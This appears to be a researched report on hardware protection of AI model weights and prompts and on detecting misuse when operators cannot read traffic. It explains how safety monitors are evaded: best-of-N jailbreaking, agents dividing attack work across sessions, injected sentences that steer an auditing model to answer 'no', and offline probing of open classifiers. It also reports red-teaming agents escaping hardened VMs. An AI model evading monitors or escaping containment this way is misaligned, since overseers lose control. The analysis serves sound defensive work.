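Intel and AMD mainly promise protection from other software on the server. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) lists the attackers that Intel's TDX should resist, including the hypervisor, the host's operating system and start-up firmware, and other virtual machines.

Intel (2025) says the memory encryption in its servers gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access. AMD excludes physical attacks from the threat model for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential VMs, and NVIDIA does the same for its design for self-hosted models.

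Many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, but they still depend on it to prevent physical tampering with the servers, because it owns the building.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can read or alter the data passing between the memory and the CPU. Researchers from KU Leuven, in Belgium, and the University of Birmingham built one for Battering RAM. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, then extended it to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). In the table, SGX is an older Intel technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole VM, and DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

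| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Physical access and privileges on the host | Physical access | Physical access and control of the host's operating system |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Systems affected | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX | DDR5 servers with Intel SGX or TDX, or AMD SEV-SNP |
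| What the attack exposes | Protected memory, which the attacker can read and alter | SGX attestation keys | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys inside an AMD confidential VM |
| Makers' reply | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives a price range of $50 to $1,000 for the first two attacks, and the upper price for WireTap comes from that range. Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

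These attacks work because of a compromise in how the servers encrypt memory. In simplified form, the memory module stores:

stored value = encrypt(key, address, data)

This formula includes nothing that changes between writes, so if a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the module stores the same scrambled value both times. An observer can't decrypt the value but can recognise it when it reappears. If a calculation uses a secret number with only 16 possible values, an observer who learns which scrambled value stands for which number can identify the secret each time it is written there.

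Intel's SGX for desktop processors avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. However, it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, too little for even a small language model, and Intel wanted up to 1 TB on servers.

Battering RAM also misdirects the CPU's reads and writes, so an attacker can replace protected data as well as observe it. Its developers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the device turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch". Until then it behaves like normal hardware, so start-up checks have difficulty detecting it. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, needed $10 of equipment, according to the news site SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD were able to fix BadRAM in software.

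Newer Intel Xeon processors have a partial defence against Battering RAM, an integrity mode that stores a short check code with each small block of memory. Intel (2026) gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others, but even at 28 bits, a random change would pass the check only about once in 268 million tries. The mode doesn't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. None of the inputs Intel lists for the code changes with each write, so an attacker could presumably put back an old block with its old code and still pass the check.

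Neither company plans to fix the underlying problem in existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption engine with a microcode update, so fixing the problem requires new hardware. AMD doesn't always exclude flaws that require physical access. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw of this kind.

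These devices don't read the accelerator's memory, because in data-centre GPUs that memory is inside the same package as the chip and there is no slot for an interposer. But the CPU's memory holds readable prompts and encryption keys, and usually the weights too while the model is loading.

Where the attacker has the server to themselves, hardware isolation badly fails the Consortium's economic test, because the equipment for an attack costs a thousand dollars, far less than a frontier model is worth. In a guarded data centre, an outsider also needs a way into the building, control of the host's software and time at the machine, which are harder to obtain than the equipment. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes for TEE.fail, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about fifteen.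 The operator already has all of this access, as does a customer running a closed model on its own premises.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked secret

An attacker who steals an attestation key can repeatedly pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine TEE without going back to the server they attacked, whereas reading a prompt from memory exposes only that prompt.

On Intel servers, a provisioning key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning key from a server that Intel's system rated fully up to date, then used it to forge reports. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

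A thief who wants weights would put more plausible measurements in the report. They could copy the approved loader's fingerprint, add their own public key and sign the result. The signature and fingerprint would pass the key service's checks, so the service, working as designed, would return the key to the weights in a form the thief could decrypt. The thief would still need the encrypted weights file, but that is often kept in ordinary cloud storage because operators assume the key is safe.

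The same trick works on prompts. If a client encrypts its prompt with the public key in a forged report, the attacker can decrypt it.

A second attestation from the GPU didn't help in the researchers' tests. They attacked applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running packaged programs in TDX. One of them, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running without any TEE protection, because the researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. The only evidence that the GPU belonged to the machine running the application came from the Intel report, which they had forged.

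In another test, the researchers attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million, without needing an attestation key. The network gives every participating server the same master key, which the researchers obtained by extracting one server's private key from memory. A group of inference servers has a similar weakness, since each one must be able to decrypt the same weights.

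### Attacks that need only software

An interposer can read Intel's attestation keys from main memory, but it can't read AMD's, which are kept in a separate security processor. On one generation of AMD chips, however, an attacker can steal the secret underlying those keys without physical access to the hardware.

AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware version, so that a break in old firmware doesn't expose newer versions. Each chip has its own root seed. Leaving out some of the layers, the firmware receives a value computed like this:

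seed for version v = root seed hashed (255 − v) times

Firmware version 20 gets the root seed hashed 235 times, and version 10 gets it hashed 245 times. Version 20 can compute version 10's value by hashing its own ten more times, but version 10 can't reverse the hash to get version 20's. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign reports as a newer version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. An attacker with this seed can sign attestation reports for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its start-up firmware. A cloud operator has both, and so does anyone who buys a used Milan server. Each seed belongs to one chip, but an attacker needs only one seed if the key service accepts reports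 from any genuine AMD processor.

AMD published a bulletin in May 2026 about the first stage of the attack, which takes over the security processor. On the second stage, the theft of the seed, AMD said its internal expert didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attacker must first exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This reply isn't convincing, because AMD introduced versioned keys to stop attackers from using flaws in old firmware to impersonate new firmware. A cautious model owner would leave Milan processors out of its key policy. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it doesn't show that AMD's later chips have the same fault.

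Researchers found several other serious flaws in 2025 and 2026. None needed special equipment.

| Flaw | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (2025), AMD | Hypervisor | Could corrupt the table that records who owns each page of memory, and so alter confidential VMs |
| EntrySign (2025), AMD | Privileged software on the host | Could load unauthorised microcode, the low-level code inside the CPU |
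| TDX review (2026), Intel | Hypervisor | One flaw gave full control of a confidential VM |
| Fabricked (2026), AMD | Start-up firmware | Could read a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports |
| StackWarp (2026), AMD | Host | Could corrupt data or redirect programs inside a confidential VM |

Fabricked is especially awkward for AMD because the company's threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted, according to Tom's Hardware. The flaw left part of the chip's memory-routing system open to changes after the protection was supposed to be active. According to Shen and Qin, AMD has issued updates for the flaws in its firmware and microcode and raised the version numbers, so a service that releases keys can refuse machines without the updates.

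Google and Intel carried out the TDX review together. TDX 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code for features such as moving a running confidential VM to another server. Besides the flaw in the table, Swidowski and colleagues found four that leaked memory belonging to TDX's own software. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. Intel's handling of the bugs is reassuring, but more may remain, since earlier reviews by Google and Microsoft had also found vulnerabilities in TDX.

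A malicious host can infer something about a program's data without breaking into the protected memory, by watching which areas of memory the program uses and how quickly the shared parts of the processor respond. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes how researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google traced confidential VMs this way. Intel replied that programmers can prevent the leak by following its guidance on writing code. In its own *TDXRay*, AMD calls the techniques known and out of scope, and recommends algorithms whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

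This advice suits a short encryption routine, which experts can rewrite so that it always accesses memory in the same order. It is much harder to apply to an entire inference server. A tokeniser, for instance, looks up pieces of text in a table, so the memory locations it reads may depend on the prompt. AMD's latest processors, the Zen 5 generation, help a little. *SNPeek* describes two features that hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the hypervisor. TEE.fail got around the hiding of encrypted memory by reading the encrypted values from the memory bus.

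Other customers on the same server are a more ordinary danger. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers (packaged programs that share one operating system) access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of the host and access other customers' data and models. NVIDIA released a fix. A confidential VM should limit the damage from such an attack, because it is designed to protect its contents from the host, but it doesn't help if the malicious container is in the same VM as the model. The GPU driver also runs inside that VM, so a flaw in the driver can expose whatever the VM contains.

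Ordinary VMs aren't a reliable barrier either. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October 2026 that the company's red-teaming agents had escaped hardened VMs.

### What packet sizes reveal about a conversation

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a streamed answer without access to the server. TLS hides the words but not the size of each packet or when it arrives. If a service sends each token separately, the packet sizes reveal the token lengths. An answer that begins "You should see a doctor" would produce lengths of 3, 6, 3, 1 and 6, ignoring spaces and assuming one token per word.

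Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed in 2024 that a language model could turn such sequences back into text. They reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare responded by padding their packets.

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that uses both packet sizes and timing to identify conversations on a chosen topic. They tested it on 28 models. For many of them, it could find 5 to 20% of the conversations about a subject such as money laundering without any false alarms, even when only one conversation in 10,000 was about that subject. An internet provider, or a government that controls one, could use the attack to make a list of people to investigate, but not to read what they had written.

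OpenAI and Microsoft then added random text of varying length to each streamed message. Services can also send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. Microsoft's researchers found that each of these measures weakened the attack but none stopped it completely. A filter that holds back text until the end of a sentence also helps, because it leaves fewer message sizes for an attacker to measure.

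Attestation does not prevent this leak, because anyone measuring the packets, including the operator, does so after they leave the TEE. In a confidential service, the padding should come from a machine that never holds the weights. Otherwise, a thief who controls the inference server could hide pieces of the weights in the padding, which everyone expects to be random.

### Proving who keeps the machine

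The main defense against physical attacks is to keep the servers in guarded buildings. This works only if customers can verify that their server is in one, but ordinary attestation shows which code a machine is running, not where the machine is. An attacker can therefore claim that a compromised server at home belongs to a large cloud company.

As a remedy, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the data centre's operator sign a list of its chips' unique numbers. Every processor that supports a TEE has such a number, which appears in the maker's certificates or the attestation report. A customer checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the chip number is on the list. If a thief forges a report with a key from a server at home, the report is tied to that server's number, which is not on the list, so the customer rejects it. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's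 tests on Intel machines.

Intel and AMD have related schemes. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a company vouch for its own machines, but only for SGX and TDX. AMD can issue cloud companies a signing key that shows which company runs a machine. *TEE Anchor* works with Intel, AMD and Arm chips, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) takes a different approach called Data Center Execution Assurance. It links the confidential VM to a TPM that the cloud company has certified, so the customer relies on what *Mind the Gap* calls "two roots of trust", the chip maker and the data-centre operator. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's weaknesses and that a TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters for a server that attests once at start-up, but the added weaknesses might.

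All of these schemes depend on trusting the organisation that vouches for the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's servers. If a technician extracts a key from a listed server, reports forged with it will carry a listed chip number and pass every check. A dishonest supplier could also steal a key before delivery, so Sakurai suggests that the organisation reset the platform's secrets when it installs the machine.

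The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, tries to rely less on the operator's word by keeping a shared register of chips and their locations. Its methods for registering a machine include visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. This is slow and expensive, but it lets outsiders see the building. A visit only shows where a server was that day, so the tags have to reveal whether anyone opens it afterwards.

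### Cancelling keys and asking two makers

Chip makers can also revoke stolen keys. After the TEE.fail team set up a program that issued fake attestations, Intel updated its revocation lists to reject them. The program's sample checking tool still accepted the fakes because it used an old copy of the list. A key service should therefore fetch a fresh list before it releases a key. The owner of a data centre can also withdraw its own endorsement, which is faster than waiting for the chip maker to act.

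Revoking a stolen attestation key works only after somebody notices the theft. The TEE.fail researchers told Intel about their attack, but a real thief would not report the theft. Revocation also can't recover weights the thief has already taken, since the thief no longer needs the key once the file is decrypted.

A key service can require valid attestations from two makers, such as Intel for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. As the borrowed NVIDIA report showed, this adds little unless the GPU's own signed evidence ties the GPU to that particular CPU. A model owner could instead split the weights' key between two key services, one on Intel machines and one on AMD machines, so that a thief who broke into one would have only half of the key. But both services must still release their halves to the inference server, so an attacker who convincingly forged that server's report would get both.

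The replies differ most in whether they help against the operator:

| Reply | Against an outside thief | Against the data centre's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded buildings | Strong | None, since the operator controls the guards |
| Proof of ownership or location | Strong against forged reports from machines elsewhere | Weak, unless outsiders inspect the site and its seals |
| Quick revocation | Useful once someone discovers the theft | Weak, because the operator can keep the theft secret |
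| Attestation from two makers | Useful if the evidence ties both chips to one machine | Some help, since the operator may have to break both |
| Memory encryption that changes with every write | Strong against devices that watch for repeated values | Equally strong, but current servers don't have it |

Developers can now get good protection against burglars, and against forged attestation reports from a server in someone's garage, by accepting only listed chips in well-guarded buildings and checking revocation lists every time. They can't get good protection against the cloud company itself. They still have to trust the company a great deal, although attestation makes it harder for the company to steal the weights because its staff would have to open a server and attach a device instead of typing a command, which would leave more witnesses and evidence.

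## Whether misuse can be detected when the operator cannot read the traffic

A chip that hides customers' prompts from the operator also hides criminals' prompts. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives and then discard the text, which is how developers have usually moderated traffic under zero data retention (ZDR). But some misuse shows up only across many requests, and detecting it requires some record of earlier ones. Developers therefore want to store traffic for a while, but many businesses buy models through a cloud company so that the developer never holds their text.

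### Why checking one request at a time isn't enough

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. People have many innocent reasons to ask each of these questions, and a filter that blocked them all would make the model much less useful to most IT departments.

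A rough calculation shows how such weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as an ordinary user to ask any one of these questions. After *n* questions, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are about:

odds = (1 / 100,000) × 3ⁿ

After one question, the odds that it came from an attacker are 3 in 100,000, far too low to act on. After twelve, they are about 5 to 1. This calculation treats the questions as independent, which they aren't, since a legitimate security tester might ask all twelve. But even a perfect filter for single questions would miss the attacker, because no single question contains enough evidence.

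Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 92%. Software that reads the stored log can easily spot 500 near-copies of one prompt.

AI agents make misuse harder to detect because they can split the work among themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anthropic's September threat report, which describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

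### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and Mythos is open only to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied on every platform that offered the models. It affected businesses that had zero data retention, but not consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

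Customers of Amazon Bedrock were especially unhappy, because with earlier models their prompts had never left AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that the new models allowed only one setting, which sent prompts and answers to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days, with human review. AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

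Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock, its neutral position between companies and model developers. He also worried that European companies' data would become subject to American legal requests. One commenter in Germany called the rule a deal breaker. Another commenter handled health data and had the contract that US law requires for sharing patient records, but only with AWS. Sending the same records to Anthropic might have needed a second contract, and it wasn't clear that Anthropic offered one.

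Customers also had reason to complain about the launch. AWS released the new setting in the same minute as the models, without warning security teams. It recorded changes to the setting under a different name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms could miss them. Administrators could block the setting across a whole organisation, but AWS had explained this only in a subsection of its documentation.

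Three days later Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. The withdrawal was separate from the retention issue. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* later announced that Fable 5 was returning to Bedrock with stronger guardrails.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic defended the retention rule as essential for catching attacks spread over several requests. It expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". The safety motive is believable, because Anthropic had little to gain commercially from annoying its largest customers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to hold the data itself.

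OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to look for patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a white paper in September, which may be why some accounts give that month instead. On 20 August Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that Anthropic was preparing something similar with more than 100 customers. The data would sit "in infrastructure you own and control", Douglas said, as quoted by The Stack. Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

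### Where the stored text is now

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. EFS lets eligible customers hold the stored text themselves. Press accounts disagree about whether this means Anthropic gave up on retention. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) is closer, and reports that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

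Eligible organisations have a temporary exemption. Until EFS is ready for them, they can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal applications, though Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement. On Bedrock, AWS will end the exemption on 31 December 2026 and then keep all traffic to these models for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection.

The default has also changed since June. Under Anthropic's current policy, retained Bedrock traffic stays with AWS and retained Google Cloud traffic stays with Google, so the original complaint about text leaving the AWS boundary no longer applies. Customers need to check which service they are buying, because Anthropic still handles the retained data on Claude Platform on AWS, a different product with a similar name.

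The companies' own documentation describes five arrangements for business customers:

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Whose staff may read it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | With Anthropic, or with AWS or Google for models bought on Bedrock or Google Cloud | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | Any business using the Fable models |
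| EFS with all its options on | The customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys | The customer's | Eligible organisations |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's | Customers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | Approved customers, for models that OpenAI has excluded from their ZDR |
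| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's, for content its classifiers have flagged | Approved customers, where OpenAI finds it necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk |

Private Retention and Safety Retention show that a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) with OpenAI is conditional. OpenAI can exclude a model from a customer's ZDR after giving the customer written notice. Even under ZDR, it keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review the image.

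Under EFS, automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff collect it, read the flagged transcripts in their own storage and report back to Anthropic. On Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs the scanner, so the text stays in that company's environment.

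Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so human reviewers may still see the data of a company that turns on only customer-owned storage. The options may also arrive at different times. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the services where Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is available, but AWS describes customer-held keys and customer-owned storage there as planned. A bank that needs both the keys and the storage should confirm that they work before its exemption ends.

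Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store, read and move the data. Agents can generate a lot of data because they often send a long history with every request. At four or five bytes a token, a million requests a day with 100,000 tokens each produce about 13.5 TB in 30 days.

Customers have another reason to join. Anthropic gives approved security professionals access tiers that allow work its filters would otherwise block, and on Bedrock it offers these tiers only to customers with EFS. This requirement is sensible because the people most likely to trigger a cyber filter by accident also have the accounts a thief would most like to use.

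### What each side still has to take on trust

The scanner has to read the text, so a customer that encrypts its logs with its own keys must still let the provider's software use those keys. The promise that no employee will read the logs therefore depends on how the provider has written and configured that software. Neither company's announcement says that the scanner runs in attested hardware.

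Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about OpenAI's scheme. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Gogia says that the design is entirely feasible but hard to verify, and that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating incidents to the customer. A bank already has people for this work, but a firm with two IT staff may not.

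Customer storage lets the customer log every read and withdraw the provider's key if something looks wrong. It also limits what an intruder can steal from the provider. The intruders that Dragos caught with decoy prompts copied requests as they passed through, but an intruder who finds a 30-day store can take a month of conversations at once. This advantage disappears if the customer secures its own storage poorly.

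The provider in turn has to trust the customer. Most companies would want to know about a thief with a stolen login or an agent that has started attacking their own database, so they have good reason to read the alerts. A customer that is itself planning an attack would ignore them or report that everything was fine, and it might delete logs before the scanner reached them. Vetting customers in advance is the main protection against this, and both companies limit their schemes to customers they have approved or judged eligible. A criminal can still steal an approved customer's login, but a new front company should find it harder to qualify.

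Storing logs separately for each customer may also hide an attack that uses accounts at several companies. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to connect events across accounts, but the announcements don't explain how a scanner would do this when the logs belong to different customers and are encrypted with different keys. Sharing alerts between customers' scanners would help, though an alert that contains only a category and a severity gives the scanners little to match. An attacker can also spread the work over three months, which is longer than a 30-day window covers.

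### Classifiers that release only a verdict

A trusted execution environment (TEE) could give customers the verification that these schemes lack. The operator would run the classifier inside the TEE, where the classifier could read the decrypted conversation but send out only a verdict. Customers could use attestation to confirm that the approved code lets nothing else leave.

The size of the verdict limits how much it can reveal. Ten categories and four levels of severity allow 40 possible alerts, so each alert can carry at most about 5.3 bits. A dishonest provider could use alerts to leak text, but a 6-kilobyte prompt would take about 9,000 of them, which a customer that receives its own copy of every alert would surely notice.

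To find patterns across requests, the protected classifier also needs a record of earlier ones. It can encrypt the full conversations with a key that only the TEE holds and keep them in ordinary storage, or it can keep a running score for each account, like the odds in the earlier calculation, and discard the text. A score takes up a few bytes and reveals very little if it leaks. But once the text is discarded, a better classifier can't re-examine it, and an accused customer can't point to the sentence that raised the score.

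With either option, whoever controls the storage could give the TEE an old copy of the stored data. If an account's score has risen for two weeks, restoring a copy from before the rise makes the account look clean again. The TEE would need a counter outside the storage owner's control to detect this.

A stricter use of classifiers is Anthropic's suggestion that its trusted loader could refuse any request without a safety classifier's signature. An intruder who took over the inference server could then no longer skip the filter. Anthropic has described only the idea, but one way to build it would be:

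1. A classifier in a protected area reads the prompt.
2. If the prompt passes, the classifier signs a hash of its exact tokens, together with the model's name and a one-time number.
3. The loader calculates the hash of the tokens it has received and checks it against the signature.
4. The loader runs the request only if they match and it has not seen the number before.

The classifier has to sign the tokens themselves. If it signed only the readable text, a compromised API server could give the classifier a question about gardening and send the loader the tokens for a question about nerve gas. The one-time number stops an attacker from reusing an old approval.

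A signature on the prompt doesn't cover the answer. Covering the answer too would require the loader to hold back each part until the classifier had signed it, which would cause the same delays as any blocking filter. The classifier also examines only one request at a time unless it has access to the account's history.

### The auditor in a box

A 2026 proposal called the "auditor in a box" addresses stored logs. The auditor doesn't receive the logs. Instead, a program examines them inside a TEE and reports a very short result. In outline, the process is:

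1. A signed plan fixes which logs the audit covers, what check it will run and what it may report.
2. The company that holds the logs encrypts them with a key that only the TEE can use to decrypt them.
3. The software in the TEE checks that the requested audit falls within the scope of the plan, and refuses it if not.
4. The software decrypts the logs and runs the check.
5. It releases the permitted result, which can be as small as one bit, a yes or a no.

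Suppose a regulator wants to know whether anyone used a hospital's AI service to plan a cyberattack. With ordinary logs, the regulator's staff would have to read patients' records to find out. With the auditor in a box, the regulator would learn only whether the program found such a conversation, and the hospital could check beforehand which program would run.

A one-bit answer strictly limits what an auditor can learn from a single question, but an auditor who may ask many questions can learn a great deal. A random password of twelve letters and digits contains a little over 71 bits, so 72 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to reveal it. One such question is whether the first character is in the first half of the alphabet. The plan therefore has to limit the number and kind of questions as well as the length of each answer.

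If the auditor's program finds no misuse, that result also applies only to the logs it received. The company could leave out records that show misuse. If the inference server numbered and signed every record as it created it, the auditor's program could detect missing records. This would work only if the server itself ran attested software, because otherwise the company could avoid creating the records.

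The proposal is still a prototype, far from a service that handles millions of conversations a day. Its privacy also depends on the TEE, and a data centre owner who can attach a device to the memory bus may be able to read the logs while the program checks them.

### One flagged conversation and its appeal

Suppose a bank engineer spends a week using a hosted model to test the bank's own login system. On Monday the engineer asks about a weakness in the software, on Wednesday about remote access, and on Friday about which activity the security tools would miss. The filter allows each request, but on Friday night the scanner links the three conversations and flags them as possible preparation for a cyberattack.

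With EFS, the bank's security staff receive a Safety Case. They open the transcripts in the bank's own storage, find the manager's approval for the test and tell Anthropic that the alert was a false alarm. Nobody at Anthropic has read the transcripts, so Anthropic has to decide whether to believe the bank's staff.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees a label such as "cyber, high severity" and can use it to decide whether to restrict the account. The bank sees the full alert. If it appeals, it can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI, such as the approval and a few of the messages. In a difficult case, the bank may have to reveal secrets to present its best evidence.

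An auditor in a box could answer one question agreed on by the bank and the developer, such as whether all the systems named in the flagged conversations are on the bank's list of approved targets. If the answer is yes, the developer can close the case without learning which systems they are. But this depends on someone thinking of the right question. If the engineer had also copied customers' passwords during the test, a yes wouldn't reveal it.

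If the bank finds that nobody approved the test, it has probably caught an intruder or a dishonest employee and will welcome the alert. Misuse is harder to establish when the customer itself intends harm and claims to be running a test. A developer that has the text can compare this claim with what the engineer typed, but one that has only the filter's verdict must either accept the claim or cut off a paying customer on evidence that no outsider has examined.

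### False alarms that nobody can inspect

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a month, of which 100 are part of an attack. The scanner catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, which is about 5,000. The share of flags that are correct is:

90 / (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

If the developer acted on every flag automatically, it would wrongly suspend about 55 conversations for each attack it stopped. If somebody spends ten minutes on each flag, the reviews take about 850 hours a month, or the full-time work of five people. Dividing the reviews among hundreds of customers makes the work manageable, but some customers will probably start closing alerts without reading them.

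Developers also use false alarms to improve their filters. If staff can read the flagged traffic and see that a filter keeps flagging chemistry homework, engineers can retrain it. A developer whose customers report only that an alarm was false knows that the filter made a mistake but not what triggered it. It could ask customers to donate examples, as OpenAI's appeals process allows, or write synthetic ones, but neither will represent the confidential work it most needs to understand.

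### Filters that attackers can study and customers must approve

Customers want to know which classifier processes their text, and the simplest way to satisfy them is to run an open model that anyone can download. But an attacker can download it too and test prompts on their own computer, where a scanner cannot detect the failed attempts.

This is a particular problem when a language model audits the logs, because the suspect wrote much of the text. An attacker who knows the auditing model can add sentences to make it answer "no", such as a false note that the bank has already reviewed the conversation. An auditor who receives only a one-bit result could not see that anything odd had happened.

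The developer can publish the surrounding code but keep the classifier's weights secret. Attackers then find it harder to prepare, but customers can't tell what the classifier flags. A provider could train it to look for merger talks or union organising, and the attestation would still be valid. Customers would need an independent examiner who could test the weights in private.

Updates create a similar conflict between safety and assurance. In an attested service, a new filter normally changes the software's fingerprint, so careful clients stop sending prompts until somebody has approved the new version. If approving a fix for a new jailbreak takes two weeks, customers either go without the service for two weeks or keep using the old version, on which the jailbreak still works.

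The developer could treat the classifier's weights as data that the approved code loads, so that new weights don't change the code's fingerprint. The developer could then update the classifier quickly, but the customer would have to accept a classifier it hasn't seen. A reasonable compromise would be to let the approved code accept only signed weights, keep the classifier's verdict very short and record a hash of every version in a public log. Customers would get urgent fixes at once, and an examiner could later check which filter had run and what it flagged. A bad classifier might still run for a few days, but it couldn't send out much text.

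### Whether more privacy can mean more safety

OpenAI's Tetali argues that privacy technology can improve both privacy and safety. In this view, encryption and attestation can support strong guardrails without making human access the default.

The argument for scanning traffic in the customer's own storage is most convincing for customers whose traffic would otherwise not be stored. If a hospital refuses to let a developer keep its prompts, the developer can check only single requests. If the hospital accepts the scanner, the developer gains a chance to catch a slow attack that those checks would miss. For customers who already accept ordinary retention, switching to the scanner could make detection worse, because the developer would lose its human reviewers and might find it harder to compare accounts.

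It is still unknown which effect is larger. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a comparison with human review of readable logs. There is also little public evidence of how often customers read their alerts, how quickly they respond or how often they report honestly.

A developer could measure much of how well misuse is detected without reading anyone's traffic. With the consent of senior managers at a few customers, it could run scripted attacks from real accounts over days or weeks, without telling the customers' security staff who handle the alerts. It could then count how many attacks the scanner flagged and how many of those the staff reported to the developer. Running the same scripts on accounts with ordinary data retention would show how much detection the developer gives up when its own staff can't read the text.
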